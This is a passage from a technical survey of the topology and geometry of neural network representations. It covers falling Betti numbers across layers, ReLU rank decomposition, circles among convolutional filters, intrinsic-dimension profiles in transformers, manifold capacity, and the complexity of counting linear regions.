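| D-II | Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked with one of A's | (9, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0) |
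| D-III | Nine hollow shells | A larger shell around each of A's and a ball inside it | (9, 0, 9) | (18, 0, 9) |

They trained networks with tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU, mostly with 15 units per layer. The limits on narrow networks did not apply because the inputs had only two or three dimensions. For each combination of data set and architecture, they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. The results therefore describe successful networks, and those in each comparison are about equally accurate.

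Naitzat and colleagues connected each point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of steps between them in this graph. Every step counts as 1, however long it is in the representation space. Ordinary distance would have been a poor basis for comparing layers, because a layer can stretch one part of the data and shrink another.

They then looked for values of k and e that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input data, and chose values near the middle of the range that worked. This gave k = 14 for D-I and k = 35 for the other two data sets. The scale was e = 2.5 for all three, which joins points up to two steps apart. They kept both values fixed for all later layers, so they had to run the search over scales, which takes more computation, only once per data set.

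Raising e above 1 cannot merge pieces, because it only joins points that are already connected by a chain of single steps. When e is at least 1, the number of pieces therefore depends only on k, while the numbers of loops and voids also depend on e.

### Betti numbers by layer

In one small example, a ReLU network with three units per layer learned to tell five discs from the square around them. From the second layer to the eighth, the number of connected pieces (b0) for the discs was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The Betti numbers of the three larger data sets fell in a similar way, nearly always ending at the lowest possible values, one piece and no holes. Repeated training runs gave similar curves.

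ReLU networks reduced the Betti numbers in the fewest layers, leaky ReLU networks needed more, and tanh networks needed the most and occasionally increased a Betti number along the way. The linked rings of D-II were the hardest to simplify, and their loops persisted through many layers in tanh networks.

Depth affected where the changes occurred. The first layers mostly changed the geometry, and the Betti numbers fell mainly in later layers. When Naitzat and colleagues used fewer layers, the reductions grew larger in the last few layers but not in the early ones, and a smaller share of the networks trained successfully. In deeper networks the reductions were more gradual. Width had less effect. Networks with 15 and 50 units per layer differed little on D-II and D-III, although very narrow networks reduced b0 sooner on D-I.

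Naitzat and colleagues suggest that these findings explain why ReLU works better than tanh and why networks benefit from many layers. They object to the usual explanation for ReLU's advantage, that its gradients do not vanish during training, because leaky ReLU has this property too yet simplifies the data more slowly. But the comparison covers only networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy, and among these, faster simplification did not lead to better classification. It therefore shows that the activation function affects how a network simplifies the data, but does not explain why ReLU performs better.

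### Digits, pulsars and banknotes

Nobody knows the correct Betti numbers for real data, so Naitzat and colleagues had to compute persistent homology at every layer. They limited these tests to networks with ten layers of ten units and accepted test accuracies of 95% to 98%. One network separated handwritten zeros from the other MNIST digits, after PCA reduced the images from 784 dimensions to 50. The table gives b0 + b1 + b2 for the zeros at three scales.

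| Activation | e | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 20 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
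| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At e = 1.5, the activation functions rank in the same order as on the simulated data, and Naitzat and colleagues see a clear reduction in complexity. At e = 3.5, the zeros have one piece and no holes from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. Since the number of pieces does not depend on e, the zeros must also form a single piece at the input when e = 1.5, and the other 524 features there must be loops and voids.

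Most of these holes are probably gaps between samples. The homology calculation used a third of the 10,000 test images. If about a tenth of those show a zero, the class had about 330 points, fewer than its 524 holes. The number of holes also falls from 524 to five when the scale increases from one step to two. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the network moves points of the same class closer together than it is evidence that handwritten zeros have a complicated topology which the network removes.

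Naitzat and colleagues found the same pattern in three real-world data sets. The first describes radio signals from pulsars and other sources with eight numbers each, the second describes genuine and forged banknotes with four, and the third describes motors with various defects using 49 measurements of electric current. On the banknotes, ReLU networks merged the genuine class into one connected piece, while tanh networks left it in two. These data sets are small and have far fewer dimensions than photographs. Naitzat and colleagues consider the topology of the set of all cat pictures well beyond reach for the foreseeable future.

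### How a ReLU layer merges points

Naitzat and colleagues speculated that a ReLU network changes the topology of data by folding it, but they did not investigate how this happens. Beshkov and Einevoll (2024) proposed a mechanism based on linear regions in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*. On each region the network computes T x + t, and the rank of T is the number of independent directions that remain in the output. Different points in a region stay different if the rank equals the input dimension m, but if the rank is lower, the map flattens the region and sends some of its points to the same output. Grouping the regions by rank gives the rank decomposition of the input space.

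A single ReLU layer can merge points only within flattened regions. Two inputs with the same output have the same units on, so they lie in the same region. The same affine map therefore applies to both, and it can send two distinct points to the same output only if its rank is below the input dimension m.

Merging points can leave the Betti numbers unchanged. In the three-unit network for the disc and the ring, T has rank 0 on the disc, so the disc shrinks to a point but keeps its Betti numbers. Beshkov and Einevoll show that the Betti numbers stay the same whenever a layer collapses a single patch that can itself shrink to a point. A ReLU layer can remove a hole by collapsing a whole circle, and it can also create holes. If it sends n separate arcs of a circle to the same point and leaves the rest intact, the result is n loops joined at that point, so b1 rises from 1 to n.

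A network with several layers can merge pieces by folding as well as by lowering the rank. In the interval example, the rank is 1 on both halves of class B, the same as the input dimension, yet the last step lays one half on top of the other. Beshkov and Einevoll's claim that topology can change only in regions of low rank is therefore too strong for such networks.

Flattening is rare in wide, randomly initialised networks. About half of a layer's units are on for a typical input, so if the layer has many times more units than the input has dimensions, nearly every region has at least as many units on as there are input dimensions. Beshkov and Einevoll tested single layers with 2 to 100 inputs and 2 to 100 units, initialising each combination randomly 100 times. The lowest rank they found rose with width until it equalled the number of inputs. They also constructed wide networks that do flatten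 parts of the input space, for example by making all the weights negative.

Training can also lower the rank. Beshkov and Einevoll trained a network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 units on MNIST, reaching a test accuracy above 98.4%. Before training, the average rank around test images was about half the width of each layer. After training it was much lower, and in the last layer it approached 7, the lower end of Pope and colleagues' estimate of the intrinsic dimension. The rank fell much less around random noise, so the drop was concentrated near the data.

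The effect of training also depended on the type of task. In a second experiment, networks with 20 inputs learned a smooth function that Beshkov and Einevoll had either left continuous or rounded to 2, 3, 4, 5 or 8 levels. Training reduced the average number of active units when the function had two or three levels, which makes the task resemble classification, but increased it when the function was continuous. This fits the idea that networks discard differences that do not affect the answer.

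Computing the rank requires no choice of neighbours or scale, unlike estimating a Betti number from sample points. But the rank counts a direction in full even if the network has compressed it almost to nothing. On MNIST, it is also hard to tell at what rank the network starts to merge images, because the data's intrinsic dimension is uncertain. The theory predicts the resulting holes only for regions of rank 0 and 1. At higher ranks, the holes depend on the angle of projection, just as the shadow of a hollow tube can be a ring or a filled shape.

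### What does a falling Betti number show?

The low Betti numbers at the output follow almost directly from successful training. Naitzat and colleagues trained their networks until the outputs were near 0 for one class and near 1 for the other. Each class then forms a tight cluster, which has one piece and no holes at any reasonable scale.

The hidden layers are more informative, because a flat cut can separate classes that are still in several pieces, like class B in the interval network. Naitzat and colleagues' networks often merged the pieces of a class before the output, although separating the classes does not require this. Correct classification alone also does not imply the similar curves across training runs, the delay until later layers or the differences between activation functions.

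These may not be changes in topology. Olah's proof shows that a tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix cannot change the topology of its input. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the falling Betti numbers in tanh networks to rounding. A computer rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 19 in double precision, or about 3.5 in a common 16-bit format. Different points can then become identical.

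Leaky ReLU is one-to-one like tanh, but it has no flat part where rounding could have this effect. In the MNIST network, the first layer reduces 50 dimensions to ten and can merge points. The next eight layers all have ten units, and almost every ten-by-ten matrix has an inverse, so these layers preserve the topology of their input. The count at e = 1.5 still fell from 340 after the first layer to 1 after the eighth. The drop must therefore reflect a change in geometry, in which points a few steps apart became close neighbours.

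For this reason, "topological simplification" in these experiments is best understood as simplification at a chosen scale. ReLU networks may simplify fastest because ReLU merges points, as the rank decomposition describes. But ReLU also compresses more strongly than leaky ReLU, which multiplied negative inputs by 0.2 in this study, and that compression could produce the same ordering even if no points merged. The Betti numbers are consistent with both explanations.

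The scale is better justified for the simulated data than for MNIST, because there it had to reproduce the input's known shape. Later layers can't be checked this way because their true Betti numbers are unknown, and the same k and e may be too coarse or too fine for the deformed data.

### Circles among the filters

*Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Gabrielsson, 2018) applies topological methods to the weights of convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image or the previous layer's output. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so it can be treated as a point in nine dimensions. The filters from many networks then form a cloud of points whose shape topological methods can analyze.

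In the companion paper, *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained 100 networks on MNIST to about 99% accuracy, which gave them 6,400 first-layer filters. They shifted and scaled each filter to a common mean and size, then kept the 30% in the densest parts of the point cloud. Using persistent homology, they found one connected piece and one long-lived loop. They also used Mapper, which groups nearby points into overlapping clusters and draws a graph linking clusters that share points. The graph showed that each filter responds to an edge between light and dark, and that the edge turns through all orientations along the loop.

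Carlsson and colleagues (2008) found a similar circle among small high-contrast patches of photographs, as part of the Klein bottle that Fefferman and colleagues cite. Naitzat and colleagues note that the Klein bottle took years to discover and that some researchers still dispute it.

The results for other networks were mixed:

- With greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, the circle appeared in the first layer after 400 training steps and broke up by 500. Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant circle in the first layer of the fully trained networks, but they did find one in the second.
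- With colour pictures, the first-layer filters formed one circle when they kept the densest 14%. When they kept 35% and changed the density estimate, the same filters formed three intersecting circles.
- In VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, the first layer had too few filters to analyse. The circle was the dominant structure in every later layer except the last.

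The result depends on the share of filters kept, just as the Betti numbers of the data depend on a setting. But the circle is easier to interpret than a falling count of holes, because a position on it corresponds to the orientation of an edge. Gabrielsson and Carlsson had to look at the filters to identify this, since any other loop would also have a Betti number of 1.

The circle also has practical uses. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) describes layers whose filters come from the circle or the Klein bottle and stay fixed during training, which should help a network learn faster. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) discusses the same idea as a starting assumption for vision networks. Carlsson and Gabrielsson tried to use geometric information about images to help networks trained on MNIST read the house numbers in SVHN, where ordinary networks did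 little better than guessing. Accuracy improved significantly, but they still judged it unacceptable.

*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) analyses activations rather than weights. It uses persistent homology to define a distance between layers, and reports that this distance captures meaningful differences between their representations. It also uses Mapper graphs to show how each layer organises related classes. Neither method requires deciding which holes are real. However, the distance measures how much a representation has changed between layers and doesn't show what the network has computed.

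Neural persistence, introduced by Rieck and colleagues (2019), is computed from a network's weights, without any data. It treats the units of two neighbouring layers as points and adds the connections between them from the strongest weight to the weakest, recording when separate groups of units join. This gives one number per layer. According to Naitzat and colleagues, Rieck and colleagues used persistent homology to monitor the weights during training and proposed a rule for when to stop.

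Girrbach and colleagues (2023) found that neural persistence largely reflects the spread of the weights, which is plausible given its definition. If all the weights had the same size, every group would join at once and neural persistence would be zero. It is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest, because most units then join late. Much of what neural persistence measures during training could therefore come from the variance of the weights, which is far easier to compute.

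## Measuring length, curvature, dimension and separability

Much of the fall in Betti numbers from layer to layer probably reflects changes in distance, which geometric measures record directly. These measures describe how much a layer stretches the data, how sharply the data bend, how many directions they spread in, and how easily a hyperplane can separate the classes. Researchers can estimate several of these measures from samples, even in language models with billions of parameters.

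### The pull-back metric

Let J be the matrix of a layer's derivatives at some input, so that a small step v in the input moves the output by about Jv. The squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix

g = JᵀJ

therefore gives the length, after the layer, of every small step before it. It is called the pull-back metric because it carries distances in the output space back to the input space. Hauser and Ray (2017) computed it for whole networks by working backwards through the layers. For two layers with derivatives J1 and J2, it is J1ᵀJ2ᵀJ2J1.

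Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and J = diag(3, 0.1). Then g = diag(9, 0.01). The layer stretches steps along the first axis threefold and shrinks steps along the second tenfold, so a small circle becomes an ellipse 30 times as long as it is wide. The layer multiplies areas by 0.3. The directions (1, 1) and (1, -1) start perpendicular and end less than 4 degrees apart. Because J has an inverse, no Betti number changes, but two classes that differ only in the second coordinate end up a tenth as far apart.

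In a ReLU network, J is the matrix T of the linear region containing the input, so g is constant within a region and can jump at its boundary. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) uses these jumps to detect the boundaries. In the first layer of the two-unit interval network, g is 1 where a unit is on and 0 on the middle interval, so it shows the collapse that the Betti numbers did not show. When some steps have length zero, g is degenerate and not strictly a metric. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) points out that this always happens when a map has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions.

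For a layer with 4,096 inputs, g has about 17 million entries at every point. It is much smaller if we consider only steps along a data manifold with known coordinates. For pictures that vary only in an object's orientation and its position along a line, g is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the representation responds to each variable, and the off-diagonal entry shows how much the two responses point in the same direction. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) uses such correlations between responses to study what a network computes, and *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) extends the method to recurrent networks, which process inputs over time. The method works well when the experimenter chose the variables, but nobody has a comparable list of coordinates for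 ordinary English sentences.

### Length and curvature in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied how a curve changes as it passes through a wide network with random weights. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ²/N, where N is the width of the previous layer. On average, each layer then multiplies the squared length of a small step by a stretch factor

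χ = σ² × (average squared slope of the activation function).

If χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart from layer to layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network chaotic. If it is below 1, nearby inputs converge and the network is ordered.

Stretching alone doesn't make a curve more complicated. Magnifying a circle threefold triples its length but divides its curvature by three, so the total turning along the circle remains 2π. An activation function such as tanh also adds new bends. For an input circle, Poole and colleagues derived the formula

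k_l = 3ψ/χ² + k_(l-1)/χ,

where k_l is the squared curvature after layer l, scaled for width, and ψ measures how strongly the activation function bends. If χ = 2, each layer halves the old squared curvature and adds 3ψ/4, so k settles at 3ψ/2. Meanwhile the length doubles every two layers. After 20 layers the curve is about 1,000 times longer and bends as sharply as ever, so its total turning has also grown exponentially. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer agreed with the theory. In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, the length of the curve, scaled in the same way, can grow at most like the square root of the width.

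Their companion paper applied a similar idea to piecewise linear networks. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, considered it intractable to describe a network's behaviour over its whole input space, so they followed it along a path x(t). The trajectory length is the length of the path's image after a given layer,

∫ |dz/dt| dt,

where z(t) is the layer's representation of x(t). They reported a lower bound on its average that grows exponentially with depth, and they found that the number of times units switch along the path is proportional to its length. This seemed to explain the power of deep networks without the hand-picked weights of the folding constructions.

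### The correction

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the published bound for ReLU networks was missing a factor of 2 in a denominator, and they confirmed the error with the original authors. For wide layers, the published bound multiplied the length by about σ per layer, and the correct one by about σ/2. The standard initialisation for ReLU networks has σ = √2, so over 20 layers the published bound implied growth by a factor of about 1,000, while the corrected one guarantees only that the length is at least about a thousandth of what it was.

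Hanin and colleagues then calculated the average directly. For a ReLU network with n_in inputs, n_out outputs and hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, the average ratio of output length to input length is approximately

C √(n_out/n_in) × exp[-(5/8)(1/n1 + ... + 1/nL)],

where C is a constant slightly below 1. With five inputs, five outputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 units, the result is about 0.84. A curve therefore becomes slightly shorter on average, and adding layers shortens it further.

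This happens because about half of a layer's ReLU units are off, which halves the squared length of a small step on average, while the weight variance of 2/N doubles it. In Poole and colleagues' terms, χ = 1, the boundary between order and chaos. Multiplying all weights and biases by 1.1 would make the length grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or about 117 over 50 layers. Exponential growth therefore requires large weights as well as depth, and the results for chaotic tanh networks still hold. Volumes shrink more than lengths. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs and the same 20 hidden layers, a ten-dimensional patch keeps on average at most about 1% of its volume.

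These theorems describe fully connected networks before training. Hanin and colleagues also ran small experiments with convolutional layers and skip connections, where length again decreased modestly with depth, but they proved nothing about trained weights. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Raghu, Poole and colleagues, reports that training trades off expressivity against stability. As with the number of linear regions, the theoretical capacity of deep networks turned out to be a poor guide to how ordinary ones behave at initialisation.

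### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common way to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a representation uses only the distances r1 and r2 from each sample point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread over a d-dimensional set, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2 around the point. The chance that r2/r1 exceeds m is then the share of the ball within distance r2/m of its centre, which is m^(-d). The second neighbour is therefore at least twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, but for only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

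The TwoNN estimator finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. With N points, the maximum likelihood estimate is

d = N / [sum of ln(r2/r1) over all points].

The density only has to be roughly constant as far as the second neighbour, so the set can be curved and unevenly sampled. But noise can hide the set's dimension at such small distances, so the GRIDE estimator compares the distance to neighbour 2k with the distance to neighbour k, for several values of k. If k is too large, curvature can distort the estimate, so researchers look for a range of k over which the estimate stays about the same.

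### Dimension by layer

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, a profile often called a hunchback. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimates at the output of these convolutional networks lay between 13 and 24 and correlated with the classifiers' accuracy.

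Valeriani and colleagues then studied two families of transformers: ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel of an image. They represented each protein or image as one point, the average of its token vectors.

| Model | Parameters | Estimated dimension at the first peak | Lowest estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | about 20 | 5–7 |
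| ESM-2 | 650 million | about 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | about 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT | 76 million | about 25 | no separate low point |
| iGPT | 455 million | 28 | 22 |
| iGPT | 1.4 billion | 32 | 22 |

The peak grew with model size, while the low value after it hardly changed, although the width of the ESM-2 models ranged from 480 to 2,560. The layers with low estimates also grouped the data most meaningfully. In these layers of ESM-2, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours belonged to its superfamily (proteins with a common ancestor), even though the count excluded its closest relatives, compared with only 40% in the last hidden layer. In the largest iGPT model, the share of neighbours with the same ImageNet label was highest, at 35%, about 40% of the way through the network. The profile can therefore help researchers choose a useful layer without labelled data.

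*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) covers five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The dimension at each layer was estimated from the last-token vectors of 20-token passages, drawn from three collections of text. Only the last token can contain information about the whole passage. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10, in vectors of width 4,096. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20 of 32. In OPT, it peaked later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second, usually smaller, peak near the end.

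Two controls suggest that the main peak reflects learning. Shuffling the words kept the estimates low throughout, and in Pythia, whose intermediate versions are public, the peak emerged during training. Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's vectors. Around the peak, the probes became worse at recovering sentence length and reached about their best accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning. Models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This correlation was calculated from only 15 combinations of model and text collection, and those that share a model are not independent.

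The two studies disagree about which layers first encode meaning. Valeriani and colleagues find it in the valley after the peak in estimated dimension. Their early test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model supported this, since sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the first low point. Cheng and colleagues find it at the peak. They attribute part of the difference to method, since they used the last token instead of an average and trained probes instead of comparing neighbours. A high estimated dimension therefore doesn't reliably indicate how good a representation is.

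More recent papers report dimension estimates for prompting, fine-tuning and reasoning in language models. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which the estimated dimension rose with the number of worked examples in a prompt and was usually higher still after fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's internal states have a dimension of about 20 to 25 as it reasons, regardless of subject matter or model size.

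### Can the true dimension rise?

Schulte and Rügamer object that the rising half of these profiles cannot show the true dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they increase distances by at most a fixed factor L. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover a d-dimensional set grows like r^(-d) as r shrinks. A Lipschitz layer sends each ball into a ball of radius Lr, so the same number of balls of radius Lr is enough to cover the output. The output's dimension therefore cannot exceed the input's. But the estimates do rise, even for a single ImageNet class in a 34-layer ResNet, and they also rise in the early layers of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia.

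Schulte and Rügamer's theorem shows that the bias in dimension estimates differs between layers, because the estimates increase where the true dimension cannot. Comparisons between layers therefore cannot be defended, as they usually are, on the grounds that the estimates are lower bounds.

The bias is worst in high dimensions, because there are no close neighbours. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. A smaller ball around the centre needs a radius of 0.01 to contain one point on average in two dimensions, but 0.91 in 100 dimensions. A point's neighbourhood then extends almost to the edge of the set, where the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d, so the estimate is too low. Curvature causes further errors at such distances.

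Unequal stretching is one possible explanation for the false rise. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold that looks one-dimensional because one coordinate has been multiplied by a large factor. A strip of length 1 and width 0.001 is two-dimensional, but 100 points sampled from it are about 0.01 apart along its length, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer widens the strip to 1, the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension has not changed. Something similar may happen with photographs, since Valeriani and colleagues note that brightness variations can distort the estimate near the input.

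There are only finitely many 20-token passages, so their representations in a language model have a strict dimension of zero in every layer. The estimates are better understood as the number of directions in which the data vary noticeably at the distance between neighbours. In that sense the peak in language models is real, and the shuffled text shows that it depends on the structure of language, but it doesn't mean that the model has added independent coordinates.

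### Manifold capacity

Intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether classes are easy to separate. Two parallel lines and two linked rings are all one-dimensional, but a flat cut separates only the lines. Manifold capacity measures separability directly. It builds on an older result about the perceptron, a single unit that sorts points by which side of a hyperplane they lie on. If P randomly placed points in N dimensions receive random labels, a hyperplane can usually separate them when P is below 2N but usually not when P is above it. The perceptron's capacity is therefore 2 points per dimension.

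*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaced the points with manifolds, such as the set of representations of all pictures of one object. Each manifold gets a single label, and a separating hyperplane must have every point of the manifold on the correct side (*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, 2021). Each additional manifold rules out some hyperplanes, and the capacity is the number of manifolds per dimension at which no hyperplane is left, for typical positions and labels.

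An extreme case shows the effect of dimension. Let each manifold be a flat sheet that extends without limit in D directions. A hyperplane can keep the whole sheet on one side only if it is parallel to all D directions. For P sheets, this uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N - PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N - PD) gives

P/N = 2 / (1 + 2D).

In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can typically separate 2,000 single points, but only 95 unbounded ten-dimensional sheets. Real class manifolds are limited in size, so a hyperplane can typically separate more of them than unbounded sheets of the same dimension, but fewer than single points.

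In general, the capacity depends on the radius of the manifolds, their manifold dimension and the correlation between their centres. The radius is the size of a manifold relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The manifold dimension is the number of directions in which it spreads, counting only those that affect a separating hyperplane. This can far exceed the intrinsic dimension, since a one-dimensional curve can wind through hundreds of directions. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that smaller values of all three properties give a higher capacity.

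Cohen and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to manifolds with correlated centres and applied it to deep image classifiers. Capacity increased through the layers as the manifolds' radius, dimension and correlations decreased. This supports the idea that image classifiers untangle classes. Unlike a falling Betti number, the increase in capacity also connects the change in shape to how easily the final hyperplane can separate the classes.

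Researchers have since made the theory less restrictive. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), earlier applications relied on crude approximations, so Chou and colleagues (2025) developed GLUE, a version that works more directly from data. *Two Speeds of Learning* uses GLUE to study how separability changes during training, including when generalisation is delayed. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) replaces class labels with numbers that a linear readout must predict to within a set tolerance. Capacity again falls as the manifolds' dimension rises.

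There has been little such work on language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying these methods to them as still at an early stage, and cites a 2020 study of word embeddings by Mamou and colleagues. The 2026 paper measures how separable concepts are at successive points in a model's reasoning, rather than only comparing layers.

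### Why these measures work on large models

The computation needed to estimate dimension depends mainly on the number of samples and the width of the representation. For 10,000 passages, a direct calculation needs about 50 million distances per layer, which a computer can handle easily. The number of linear regions doesn't matter, and the model needn't have any, so the method also works with GELU and attention. Estimating capacity likewise requires only a sample of representations from each class. Stretching in a direction v can be measured by computing the vector Jv, without constructing the full matrix g.

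Each iGPT representation contains up to 524,288 numbers, too many for Valeriani and colleagues to compute distances between 90,000 representations. They therefore averaged each one over the image to get a vector of manageable size. In a test on CIFAR-10, averaging lowered the estimated dimension, but the profile kept its general shape.

The larger problem is that very different representations can give the same result. A circle, a figure of eight and a straight line all have dimension 1, so an estimate of dimension cannot identify the curved features that researchers have found in language models. Rotating a representation changes none of these measures, although it changes what every unit responds to. Capacity averages over random labels, so it can be low even when the labelling a task requires is easy to separate.

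The measures also don't identify what the directions represent. A model could use ten directions to represent grammar or ten to represent topics, with the same estimated dimension in both cases. Cheng and colleagues could link their peak to grammar and meaning only because they also trained probes on sentences with known properties.

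## Why computation and sampling become infeasible as dimension grows

Dimension and capacity can still be estimated in large models because each estimate reduces a cloud of points to a single number. Fully describing a network's regions, or the holes in its data, raises four separate problems, each of which depends on a different dimension. The number of regions grows with the number of inputs and hidden units. The computation needed for persistent homology grows with the number of points and the dimension of the holes. The number of samples needed grows with the intrinsic dimension of the data. The effect of noise grows with the width of the representation.

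### The number of regions

A ReLU network with 100 hidden units has at most 2^100 activation patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the units form one layer on a 784-pixel image, almost any choice of weights produces all of these patterns, because the layer has fewer units than inputs. Some patterns may occur only at impossible pixel values, such as a brightness below zero, so actual images may produce fewer. Listing all 2^100 patterns at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

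Counting regions can be much easier than listing them. For this single layer, Zaslavsky's formula gives the number without examining any region. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) studied how hard counting is in general and found six definitions of a linear region in earlier papers. Two are based on activation patterns, and four depend only on the function the network computes. For one network with six hidden units, the six definitions give counts ranging from 3 to 7.

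Their results use two standard classes of problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all such choices. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

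| Hidden layers | Problem | Result | Definitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there more than one region? | Polynomial time | All six |
| 1 | Exact number of regions | #P-hard | All six |
| 2 or more | Is there more than one region? | NP-hard | The four based on the function |
| 2 or more | Approximate number of regions | NP-hard | The four based on the function |
| Any number | Exact number of regions | Polynomial memory is enough | Three of the six |

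A network with one hidden layer can have several units but only one region, because the units' bends may cancel. For example, ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) equals x. The fast algorithm groups units that share a hyperplane and checks whether the bends in each group cancel.

With two hidden layers, this question becomes as hard as solving logical formulas. Take a formula with n variables, and treat each assignment of true and false as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with coordinates 1 and 0. Stargalla and colleagues build a network that computes

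f(x) = ReLU(T(x) + ε - U(x)),

where T is zero at the corners and negative everywhere else, ε is a small positive number, and U gives, at each corner, the number of the formula's conditions that the assignment violates. If an assignment satisfies the formula, f has a small bump of height ε at that corner. If none does, f is zero everywhere and has a single region. A fast test for a second region would therefore solve every such formula. The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function.

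Approximation does not help in the worst case. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, even computing an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 2^n is NP-hard. The same is true with two hidden layers for a slightly smaller factor.

A program can use little memory, as in the last row of the table, and still take exponential time. To count activation patterns, it can go through all 2^N combinations for N units, test each with linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities), and keep only a running total. For 100 units, this takes 2^100 tests.

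### What hardness means for trained networks

If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, these theorems rule out an algorithm that counts regions quickly for every network, but counting could still be easy for trained networks. The proof for one hidden layer uses networks without biases, so all the hyperplanes pass through the origin. A slight random change to the weights and biases puts the hyperplanes in general position, and Zaslavsky's formula then gives the count. The networks built from logical formulas are just as artificial. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions, but they also prove that counting can be hard even when a network has relatively few regions.

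The number of regions matters more than worst-case hardness when the goal is to list every region, because any algorithm must write out each one. A typical method starts from the region containing some input and finds that region's faces by solving one linear program per unit. It then crosses each face into the next region and repeats.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra and colleagues, 2017) gave an early exact count of the regions, for MNIST networks with 22 hidden units. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) reached 30 units by running 99 processes in parallel, on networks trained to recognise 15 classes of handwritten characters. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) listed the regions within a bounded range of inputs for much larger networks with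 few inputs.

| Source | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drammis and colleagues | 196 to 784 | up to 30 | over 100 million |
| Gaines and Bi | 5 | 64 | about 5 million |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | 5 | 300 | 39,835 |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | 8 | 128 | 734 |
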